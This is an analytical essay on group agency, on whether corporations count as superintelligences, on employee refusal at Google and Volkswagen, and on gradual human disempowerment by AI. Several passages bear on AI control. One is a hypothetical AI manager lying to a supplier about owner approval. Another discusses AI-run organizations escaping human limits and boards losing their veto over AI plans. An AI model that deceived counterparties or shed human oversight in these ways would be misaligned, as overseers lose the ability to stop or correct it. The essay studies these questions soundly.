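Each judge reasons well, yet majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable, a combination the law rules out. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to cases like this in courts, and Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma.

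In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Suppose a voting rule must handle any consistent opinions the members might hold, count all members equally, and settle every question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question. No such rule can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of judgements on connected questions like these.

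If the court votes only on the outcome, it finds the defendant not liable, but no reason for that decision has majority support. If it votes on each of the two conditions and lets those votes settle the verdict, it finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think otherwise. In that case, anyone who predicted the verdict by asking each judge who should win would be wrong.

List and Pettit see the beginnings of a group mind in the second procedure. The court's verdict still depends entirely on the judges' opinions and the rule for combining them, with no separate entity involved. But it does not match the judges' opinions on the verdict itself, so an observer has to keep track of the court's commitments as well as the judges'. List and Pettit think Hobbes's theory makes the group much less interesting, because anyone who knows what an authorized monarch wants already knows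 what the group wants.

The problem also arises over time. Pettit describes a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September must decide whether to spend more on everything else. Without borrowing, it can't do all three, though a different majority may favour each. If the party wants anyone to take its promises seriously, it must sometimes stick to earlier decisions against the current wishes of most members. A company that has signed contracts and published a strategy is in a similar position.

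But few companies run on votes. Managers give instructions, and a small firm may do whatever its founder likes. Kuipers allows for this by treating independence as a matter of degree. A tiny company's agency is indistinguishable from its founder's, but Apple forced out its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985, which would have been impossible if the two had been the same agent. Kuipers accepts that the departure could also be described as a quarrel that Jobs lost to other managers, but says that the quarrel was how the company made its decision, much as competing signals between nerve cells determine what a brain does.

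### Do only the members act?

An individualist will say that only people acted in the quarrel. They voted against Jobs and typed the announcement, and "Apple" is shorthand for them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg raised a similar objection to Hobbes, which Skinner discusses. If a master orders a servant to pay a stranger, the master may owe the money just as if he had paid it himself, but the servant, not the master, made the payment. Skinner answers that Hobbes needs only the claim about responsibility, which Feinberg's point does not refute. That is a fair defence of Hobbes, but it gives up the idea that the artificial person literally does anything.

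Company law contains the same disagreement. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) describes three theories of the corporation. Under the aggregate theory, a corporation is a set of people who have agreed to act as one for convenience. Under the fiction theory, it exists because the state says so. Under the realist theory, it acquires its own interests and identity, and some realists hold that it is also a moral person. Chesterman finds that legislators and judges favour the realist theory less than theorists do, and quotes the philosopher John Dewey's remark that courts manage without agreeing on any theory.

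List and Pettit can accept that every movement in a company is made by some person. The issue is what explains the pattern of those movements. If a bank keeps selling bad loans after its sales staff, their managers and its chief executive have all left, individual motives explain each sale but not why new people keep making them. An individualist can add the bonus scheme and the people who designed it, which is often enough and identifies someone to blame. This explanation is less convincing when no one designed the result and each person acted reasonably, as with the judges. Then either nobody is responsible or the group is, and List and Pettit choose the group. They think members can also be responsible for how they set the group up and what they do in it.

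On balance, the case for group agency is good for organizations with firm procedures and high turnover, and poor for small firms and crowds. It supports a modest version of the claim that corporations act on goals. A company can keep pursuing a goal that few of its members share, but this depends on procedures that its members can ignore or change.

### From group agents to AI

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List extended the argument to machines. In his view, an organization or a computer can have the beliefs and goals that make something an agent. He thinks corporations and autonomous AI systems raise similar questions about responsibility because both are non-human agents that affect people's lives. He tentatively concludes that AI systems, like corporations, might under certain conditions be morally responsible agents and hold limited legal rights.

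List thinks something can be an agent without being responsible for what it does. A chess program, for example, pursues a goal but cannot judge whether its conduct is right. He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if either engineers have built them to respond to moral considerations or some arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

Chesterman thinks the parallel with corporations fails here. Corporations consist of human beings, and one can ultimately trace their decisions to human agents and shareholders. An AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. If the law made a self-driving car a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. He concludes that no legal system should grant AI legal personality at present. List's second condition partly answers this worry, since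 someone with money would have to accept liability in advance. But Chesterman is right that a theory of agency cannot by itself provide someone who can pay damages.

### A representative who is not human

Hobbes's account of responsibility depends on who can fill each role. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, bridges, hospitals and idols appear only as things that someone represents. Apart from the Holy Ghost, who speaks for God, every representative he mentions is a human being or a body of them. He takes this for granted in his rules for contracts. If a representative acts within his authority, the contract binds those who gave it to him. If he only pretends to have it, the contract binds him alone, "there being no Author but himselfe". In either case the other party has a human being to pursue.

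An AI-run organization could have a machine as its representative. Suppose an AI manager falsely tells a supplier that the owners have approved an order. By Hobbes's rules, the owners owe nothing. The manager has no property and nothing to fear from a court, so the supplier cannot recover its loss from anyone.

The law can avoid this by treating the AI as a tool. Chesterman notes that electronic agents already make contracts for people, and that when one errs the law treats it as an extension of its user, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. This works well if the user decided to make a contract. It is less convincing if the owners set up the system years ago, do not follow what it does, and could not understand its reasons if they tried. They would still be liable, which may be the right result, but it would be a fiction to say that they were the ones acting. Laws that require human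 directors formally keep a person in Hobbes's role, whether or not that person decides anything.

For Hobbes, a state is only a word and can do nothing unless someone represents it. An AI-run organization could keep ordering goods, paying bills and answering letters with no human representative, which his theory doesn't allow for. Runciman sees this possibility when he writes that states and corporations have not yet been able to fully escape their human make-up, and that thinking machines may change this.

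AI-run firms also pose a problem for the individualist, who holds that only members act. If the members doing the work are AI systems, then either those systems are agents or nobody is running the firm. List and Pettit's account avoids this choice because their definition doesn't require a group's parts to be human. It would also cover a group of AI systems that never disagreed, which might be true of copies of one model. In that case, though, the argument from the three judges would do little to show that the group's goals differ from its members'.

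## Are corporations superintelligent?

A company can have goals of its own and still be bad at reaching them. Step 2 of the argument is that corporations outperform any individual human, and step 4 is that they are therefore already superintelligences. Whether that follows depends on the kind of superiority, and Bostrom distinguishes three kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Bostrom's three forms

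A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better, roughly as humans think better than other animals. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a study guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that such a system is best at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and that it improves when it gains more minds or organizes them better.

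Companies clearly lack speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, points out that no number of people working together could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second per move. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity either. The site places companies closest to collective superintelligence, since they can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once.

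Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes today's companies. As EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reports it, the system's performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system". Today's companies, states and scientific communities are themselves current cognitive systems, so none of them can qualify. Bostrom acknowledges that this threshold is set relative to the early twenty-first century, and that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Ice Age.

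Bostrom's threshold for collective superintelligence is odd because it moves with history, which makes the collective form hard to compare with the other two. But it suits his purpose, because he is interested in a system that could prevail against everyone else combined. A big retailer can do far more than any of its customers, which matters a lot to a customer in a dispute with it, but it also faces other retailers, banks, unions and governments with similar abilities. Its advantage over one person is no reason to expect from it what Bostrom expects of a system that outclasses all existing organizations.

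### Airliners and Go

In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky considers abilities one at a time and judges companies strongly superhuman at thinking that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner. Miles makes the same point about SpaceX and rockets, and attributes the advantage to specialization. One person knows engines, another aerodynamics, another avionics, so the team is expert in more subjects than any one person could master. But its knowledge of each subject is still that of a human expert.

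Other tasks don't divide in this way. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. It could do little better than let its strongest player play, and it would lose to the world champion. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like airliner design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their chief executive.

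He also uses two stricter tests. An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to some observer, if the observer cannot find predictable errors in its beliefs. It is instrumentally efficient if the observer cannot find a better way for it to reach its goals. A comment under AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* illustrates the second test with chess. If a modern chess program makes a move that looks wrong to a grandmaster, the grandmaster should conclude that he has missed something. People don't trust companies' decisions in this way. According to the comment, a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive, because investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake but had no way to make money by correcting it.

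A reply to the comment objects that efficiency is relative, so an institution can be efficient compared with some people and not with others. That is fair, and a company could be beyond the criticism of most of its customers. But the objection doesn't support the claim that companies are superintelligent in general, because well-informed outsiders often find fault with their plans.

Companies have many abilities that a thermostat or a chess program lacks, because their employees have them. They can reason about any subject, understand the wider situation they operate in, and model people well enough to deceive them. Yudkowsky thinks that because these abilities come from employees, companies make the kind of plans that people can anticipate. The main exception is a company whose researchers know something that nobody outside it knows.

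### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated chess player, played a single game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part and chose their moves by vote. Four young players recommended moves, and a group of Russian grandmasters and many amateurs with chess software posted analysis. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

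Yudkowsky and Miles both cite Kasparov's game against the World as evidence that many ordinary minds don't add up to a genius, but the crowd played better than this suggests. Kasparov said he spent more time analysing this game than any other, and he admitted to reading his opponents' discussion board while it went on. The crowd also became better organized. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four official advisers, kept a running tree of everyone's suggestions and their refutations, and stronger players began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Later computer analysis showed that the position at that point was a draw with best play.

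The crowd made its losing mistake at move 54, when it voted to push a pawn, as Krush and others had recommended. This gave Kasparov a forced win. Étienne Bacrot, another adviser, had recommended a queen move that would have held the draw.

Later crowds have done somewhat better. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, on Chess.com, reports that Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew in 2025 with more than 143,000 people who had five coaches. On the fifth move, 35 per cent of the voters chose a blunder that would have lost a piece, and the crowd avoided playing it by only 700 votes. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports that Viswanathan Anand had beaten about 70,000 opponents a year earlier. With good coaching and plenty of time, a crowd seems able to play about as well as the best human, but a chess program plays far better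 than either.

### How much better is the best of many ideas?

When a company cannot divide a task, it can still get more from its people by asking everyone for an idea and using the best one. To test how far this could go, Miles built a small model and simulated it a hundred million times.

The quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two-thirds of ideas therefore score between 80 and 120. A group of *n* people has *n* independent ideas and keeps the best. The expected quality of that idea is

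100 + 20 × *m*(*n*),

where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two people *m* is about 0.56, for a hundred about 2.51 and for a thousand about 3.24. The group's best idea therefore averages about 111, 150 and 165.

Miles gives lower figures in the video, about 107 for two people, 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand. These imply a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12, not 20. The error affects the size of the gain, but he is right that the gain grows more and more slowly.

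The reason is the shape of the bell curve's tail. The chance that one idea lands more than *z* standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−*z*²/2). A group of *n* people can expect about one such idea when *n* times that chance is about 1, which gives *z* ≈ √(2 ln *n*), where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula overshoots somewhat for groups of ordinary size, but it shows how the gain behaves. Multiplying the group by ten adds a fixed amount to the logarithm, and the square root makes each further gain smaller. Going from a hundred people to a thousand adds about 15 points. Going from a thousand to a million adds only about 32 more, and the human population of seven billion or so would reach about 228.

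One person working alone would match the typical best idea of a group of a thousand less than once in a thousand attempts. But the group's best idea is always one that some person could have had, and Miles sees no such limit on AI.

He also says that the model overstates what companies can do, because colleagues who have read the same books and sat through the same meetings don't have independent ideas. If the quality of any two members' ideas has a correlation of ρ, each idea's quality has a part that everyone shares and a part that is the member's own. Picking the best idea benefits only from the differences between members, so the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

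| People | Independent ideas | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 104 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 110 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 121 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 169 | 131 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a million people do no better than ten people who think independently.

### Recognizing the best idea

The model also assumes that the group knows which of its ideas is best. Miles thinks judging ideas is often easier than inventing them, but can still be difficult or expensive. Anyone can see that a rocket was badly designed once it has exploded, but seeing this in the blueprints takes nearly the same skill as designing a good rocket.

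Suppose the model also includes a manager who scores every idea, and her scores have a correlation of *r* with the ideas' true quality. If the ideas are independent, the expected gain over an average idea is multiplied by *r*. With *r* at 0.5, the idea she scores highest out of a thousand averages about 132 instead of 165. If her scores are pure guesswork, a thousand people do no better on average than one.

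Miles takes his example of an idea too good for people to recognize from Go. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to a commentator, but the move more or less won the game. Miles argues that a company playing Go would never have made this move, because its leaders would have rejected it even if an employee had suggested it. A company's strategy is therefore limited by what its decision-makers can recognize as good.

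This limit is weaker where a company can try things out. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, notes that research on collective problem-solving usually assumes that a best answer exists. In that research, groups converge as their members see how well other people's solutions perform. A software company can compare two versions of a web page by counting clicks, but it can't test a merger this way.

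The same difficulty may affect science as a whole. Bostrom imagines a planet with so many people that 700,000 of them are of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, and he expects new ideas to appear there very quickly. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5* replied that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton. Using four lists, the reader had counted significant advances per scientist and found that they fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organization, because scientists can produce more work but cannot read or recognize it all.

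Another reader, who worked on graphene, gave a simpler explanation. The first experiments on the material were easy and earned a Nobel Prize, and each later one was harder. Both explanations fit the decline, and the discussion contains no evidence for choosing between them. Either way, the return from adding people to a large group is much less than proportional.

### Is there such a thing as a group's intelligence?

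Experiments on small groups, several of which AI Impacts collected, are more encouraging than the model. In 1932 Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved them much more often. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had usually rejected them. Gordon found in 1924 that the average of many people's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than the individual guesses, and that averages from larger groups were more accurate still. But in Taylor and Faust's 1952 experiment with games of twenty questions, pairs beat individuals and groups of four did no better than pairs.

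People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *g versus c* traces this finding to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 proposed a general factor, now called *g*, to explain it. In 2010, Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for an equivalent in groups. They gave small groups visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, negotiations over limited resources and games of checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. This general ability, which they called *c*, depended more on how well the members coordinated than on their average intelligence or that of the cleverest member.

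Others have disputed both parts of the finding. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data from this research in 2017 and found little support for a single general factor. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies with 312 people, in which the members' individual IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. If they are right, recruiting clever people is the main way to get a clever group.

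Neither result would show that companies are superintelligent. A factor like *c* ranks groups against one another, and a group can rank high without being better than its best member. The studies also tested small groups of strangers in a laboratory, who had none of the departments, budgets and written procedures that a company with 100,000 employees depends on.

### Can organizations improve their own thinking?

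Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns an intelligence explosion, in which a system makes itself smarter, uses the added ability to improve itself again, and so gets far ahead of everyone. Nothing in the idea itself requires the system to be software, so anyone who expects this of AI needs to explain why companies have not done it.

Yudkowsky argues that a company's basic thinking happens in human brains, which the company cannot redesign. It can reorganize its staff, but this tends to create too much bureaucracy. He adds that companies neglect improvements they could make, such as internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions like whether a product will ship on time. Very few companies have one, and he suspects this is because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

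In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, Sebastian Benthall argued instead that many organizations are already more intelligent than any human. He counts an organization's computers as part of it, along with its people. He also argued that many organizations work hard to become more intelligent by hiring analysts, buying computing power and paying for AI research.

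Luke Muehlhauser had told Benthall that a superintelligence must be at least as good as humans at just about everything, including music and social manipulation, a standard no organization meets. He added that an organization's brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. Benthall replied that only the skills relevant to an organization's goals should count, so an oil company doesn't need to compose symphonies, and that organizations also own warehouses of computers.

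The first reply uses a much lower standard for superintelligence, one that a chess program with no goal except winning at chess would meet. The second reply is much better, and it explains why the question is harder now than when companies ran on paper. But it supports the comparison less than it seems to. A company that becomes cleverer by replacing human thinking with machine thinking escapes its human limits to the extent that it becomes an AI-run organization. Its success would be evidence about AI, and the history of companies staffed by people would be little help in predicting how far it could go.

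One reader objected to Benthall that organizations suffer severe diminishing returns as they grow, and another answered that they rule the world anyway. Both can be right, because organizations can keep growing even when each addition brings less than the one before.

### Which ceilings would an organization of AI instances share?

Step 2 holds for human companies on work that can be divided into parts, which includes much of the work in a modern economy. It does not hold for strategy, single brilliant insights or quick reactions, where a company is at best about as good as its best people and often worse. So human companies are collectively intelligent on a large scale, but step 4 fails if "superintelligence" has its usual meaning.

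An organization made of AI instances would keep some of these limits. It would get the same diminishing returns from selecting the best of many attempts. Its instances may also think more alike than human colleagues do if they all come from one model, in which case the right-hand column of the table would be closer to the truth. Improving the AI model is a much better way to get a great strategist than running a million copies of a mediocre one. In Miles's model, raising every member's average from 100 to 115 does as much as expanding the group from a hundred members to a thousand. A human company can raise its average only by hiring from a limited supply of better people, while an organization of AI instances could improve every member at once by switching to a better model.

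Some solutions would also remain expensive to check. A smarter engineer still has to test the rocket, though she may need fewer tests. A later paper, Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), argues against an intelligence explosion on related grounds: a system can improve its predictions only so far by changing itself, because it also needs data about the world. This limit applies to any AI-run organization whose business depends on facts it does not yet have.

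The brain's fixed design is the clearest limit that an organization run by AI would escape. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom's list of digital advantages, which includes components millions of times faster than neurons, software that engineers can edit, unlimited copying and, for some kinds of AI, shared memories. Each AI instance could also work much faster than a person, so the organization need not react as slowly as a company.

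Communication is a more doubtful case. Yudkowsky contrasts people, who have to explain themselves to one another in words, with an AI that grows into one larger brain. AI instances that send each other written messages are more like the people. They wouldn't need to train newcomers, but they could still misread each other's messages.

The recognition ceiling depends on who makes the final decision. If a human board has to understand and approve every major plan, its judgement limits what the organization can do, and it would probably reject a plan like AlphaGo's move 37. Competitors without such a board would have an advantage wherever the AI's judgement was better, so there would be pressure to let the AI decide. But the board may be unable to tell a brilliant plan from a disastrous one that looks equally strange. Removing its veto would lift a limit on the organization's ability, but would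 also remove one of the few points at which a person could stop a disastrous plan.

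## What can an organization do if its own staff refuse?

A company's limited intelligence restricts what it can plan, and it also depends on its staff to carry out those plans. A board can vote to dump waste in a river, but the person who has to drive the tanker there and open the valve can refuse.

Employees can refuse a task, strike or resign, which deprives the company of work it needs. They can also leak documents or testify, which doesn't stop the work but informs people who may be able to stop it, such as journalists, regulators and courts.

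Staff can refuse an order even if they have no stake in the outcome. The tanker driver might live a hundred miles from the river and lose nothing if the fish die, but can still close the valve. The people who fish there have a great deal at stake but no way to close it. Harm to a company's own owners and staff also restrains it, and could do so even if nobody ever disobeyed.

### Google's staff and the Pentagon

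In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts interpret drone footage. According to The Intercept (2018), Google tried to conceal its role by working through another company. Its executives played down the contract as worth $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to end the work (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*), and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019.

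A dozen resignations could not have stopped a company of Google's size from doing the work. Managers probably feared that many more engineers would follow, at a time when good ones were hard to replace. The staff also needed the leak, because people cannot refuse to take part in work they don't know about.

The staff's victory was limited. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it did not promise to give up other military AI work, and it removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025. The Pentagon continued the project with another supplier. Palantir, a data-analysis company, stepped in soon after Google left, and the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

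Eight years later Google's staff tried again and failed. In April 2026 news leaked that Google was about to let the American military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the agreement, and about a thousand had eventually signed. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

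Current and former employees gave several reasons for the difference to Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. They said layoffs had made staff more cautious. Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that employees used to organize in 2018, and some employees did not know about the new contract. Rival firms had accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was not alone. One former employee, who had resigned over Maven, said that companies now think AI may be able to replace engineers.

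This one case doesn't show how much each reason mattered. But if the last reason is right, automation can reduce staff's bargaining power before it replaces any of them, because a manager who expects to need fewer engineers has less reason to fear losing them.

Staff at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, have since tried to strengthen their position. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that staff in Britain voted to unionize and want the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Some were considering "research strikes", in which they would decline to work on certain projects, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that in October a research engineer resigned over the military contracts. In November two unions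 asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, which would cover roughly 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

### Why staff often comply

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that the power to refuse does little good when staff don't use it. The company's diesel engines could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides at an acceptable cost. From 2006 its engineers developed software that detected when a car was being tested for emissions, ran the pollution controls fully during the test, and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

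According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, some engineers raised concerns during development, and a manager told them to carry on and not to get caught. They continued the work. Objecting inside the company left the decision with the managers, and only refusing to write the code or calling a regulator would have prevented that.

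A large organization can often divide a harmful project so that most of the people who help with it see only a harmless part. Most of Volkswagen's workers never had to decide whether to take part in its emissions fraud. The people who assembled and sold the cars did not know what the software did, so the fraud needed the cooperation of relatively few.

Outsiders found Volkswagen's emissions fraud. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove the company's cars on ordinary roads and recorded emissions up to about 35 times the legal limit. They published the results in May 2014, and company staff then spent more than a year giving regulators false explanations. In August 2015 one employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that the cars behaved differently in tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating the next month.

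A carmaker run by AI might have no such employee, but the researchers' equipment would have worked just as well on its cars. Outsiders can catch an organization without help from its staff when they can measure the harm, though in this case it took them years.

### A letter from the people building AI

Employees of the leading AI companies are unusually well placed to refuse, because their skills are scarce and their employers compete for them. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

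The people who signed the letter did not threaten to stop work, and they addressed the government, not their employers. Fortune (2026) lists some of their bosses among the signers, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. So the letter put some pressure on the companies, but much less than a strike would have.

The reason, according to the statement, is that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise reported a growing consensus that a slowdown may be necessary and that no single laboratory can risk starting one. Staff who stopped work at one company would face the same problem as Maven's opponents, because a rival could do the work instead. Refusal would have to spread across companies, and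 probably across borders.

The companies responded more warmly than the government did. OpenAI said in a statement that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that the company hoped to help build the means to do so (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

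Amodei went further than the letter that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, partly because recent progress had been so fast. At the end of November he published an outline for legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and some lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence said his plan was too weak, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). By early December, OpenAI had agreed to let in some form of embedded outside evaluators, as thezvi noted in *AI #197*, and had released another frontier model.

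The letter probably deserves little credit for this. Anthropic's chief executive, who delayed the company's model, had signed the letter but already had the authority to order a delay. The letter did let employees and executives at rival companies see how many others shared their worry, and rivals would need to know that to cooperate.

### Institutions that need people

Staff are one case of a wider dependence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole economies, cultures and states treat people tolerably because they cannot run without them. They make six claims:

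1. Large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through actions such as voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. They also do so implicitly, because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
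4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company with more economic power, for example, can influence the laws that govern it and become richer still.
6. If enough of them drift, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may eventually struggle even to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues call the implicit influence in the second claim "implicit alignment". In their example, farmers, hauliers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly out of self-interest, and the drinker can pay for it because she does useful work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and so would the share of the economy devoted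 to what wage-earners want to buy.

States depend on their people for taxes, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive. It also has to avoid mistreating the groups its soldiers and police come from, and soldiers can refuse an order to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. An automated army would remove this restraint, and automated surveillance would make protest easier to prevent.

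Explicit and implicit influence are less separate than the second claim implies. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the firm needs those customers. A vote, by contrast, has legal force whether or not the voter is useful. But a government that loses an election leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed. AI would therefore undermine some explicit controls directly and leave others legally in place but harder to enforce.

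All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because firms and states that keep people in charge will lose ground to those that do not. They think taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would then depend entirely on a state that no longer depended on them.

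### States that live on oil

No state has ever been able to do without people, so nobody can test this argument directly. The nearest evidence comes from states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as examples of governments that need their citizens less.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, he found that those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic several years later, after allowing for income, religion and earlier type of government. The pattern held outside the Middle East, and exports of other minerals had a similar effect. He found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments tax little and spend freely, so citizens demand less of them. They can afford more internal security forces. And their people may be slower to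 move into the skilled work that tends to go with demands for democracy.

The first explanation is close to implicit alignment, but the design has a weakness. Countries with a lot of oil may differ from others in ways that the data do not capture. For example, a country that had weak institutions before anyone drilled there might have stayed authoritarian even without oil.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to get around this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and tested whether rising income from oil, gas and minerals made each country less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They found no such effect in the long run, and in some tests resource income was associated with slightly more democracy.

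Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hid a change in who profited from oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit in many producing countries. Then governments nationalized the industry and began to collect the money themselves. In the same data, Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth did hinder transitions to democracy after nationalization.

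If this is right, the effect depends on who receives the revenue, and the same would probably hold for AI. A government that owned or heavily taxed AI companies would be in the position of an oil state after nationalization. A government whose AI companies were foreign and paid it little would not become independent of its citizens in this way, though they might still lose their jobs.

Oil reduces a government's need for its people's money, but oil states cannot show what a government would do if it no longer needed its people's money or obedience. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a windfall, but it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work. Authoritarian oil states still need soldiers and police.

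### Does being needed protect people?

The claim that social systems are broadly aligned with people's wishes is easy to attack. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the preferences of different groups. It found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did, once the preferences of affluent citizens and organized interest groups were accounted for. Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because they agree with affluent Americans on most issues, but the finding counts against the theory that voting keeps the state aligned with citizens' wishes.

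Kulveit and colleagues partly concede the point. They call social systems "fairly aligned" in their main text, but say in a footnote only that some mechanisms maintain some degree of alignment. They also mention human trafficking, genocide and the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy. The footnote's weaker claim is enough for most of their argument, since a system that serves people badly can still become much worse.

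Slavery is a more serious difficulty, because an institution that needs people's labour has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to treat them well. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on the people they enslaved, which gave them a reason to use whips, patrols and laws against escape. Several Gulf states today rely on migrant workers, who make up most of their population and have few political rights.

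The ability to withhold what an institution needs protects people. Enslaved people resisted by working slowly, escaping and rebelling, but at terrible risk, whereas Google's engineers could resign and find another job. Implicit alignment therefore depends on laws, savings and alternative employers as well as on the need for labour, and it has always been weak for people without those protections.

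This makes the forecast less sweeping, because losing economic importance would hurt some groups much more than others. It also gives a reason to worry earlier, because people who keep their jobs can lose their protection if they can't find other work. AI could make jobs that scarce long before it makes human work unnecessary.

### Could an AI refuse instead?

AI systems that replace human staff might still refuse harmful orders. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, because such attempts have historically needed the cooperation of many people, and replacing those people with AI could remove that check.

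Whether an AI system can keep refusing depends on who can change it. Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon is the clearest evidence so far. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that Google had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request and could not veto particular uses. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, read the terms the same way and said that if a technical safeguard stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it. An employer can dismiss a soldier or an engineer who refuses but then has to find a replacement, who may refuse too, whereas an owner who can retrain a model or remove its filters can change every copy at once.

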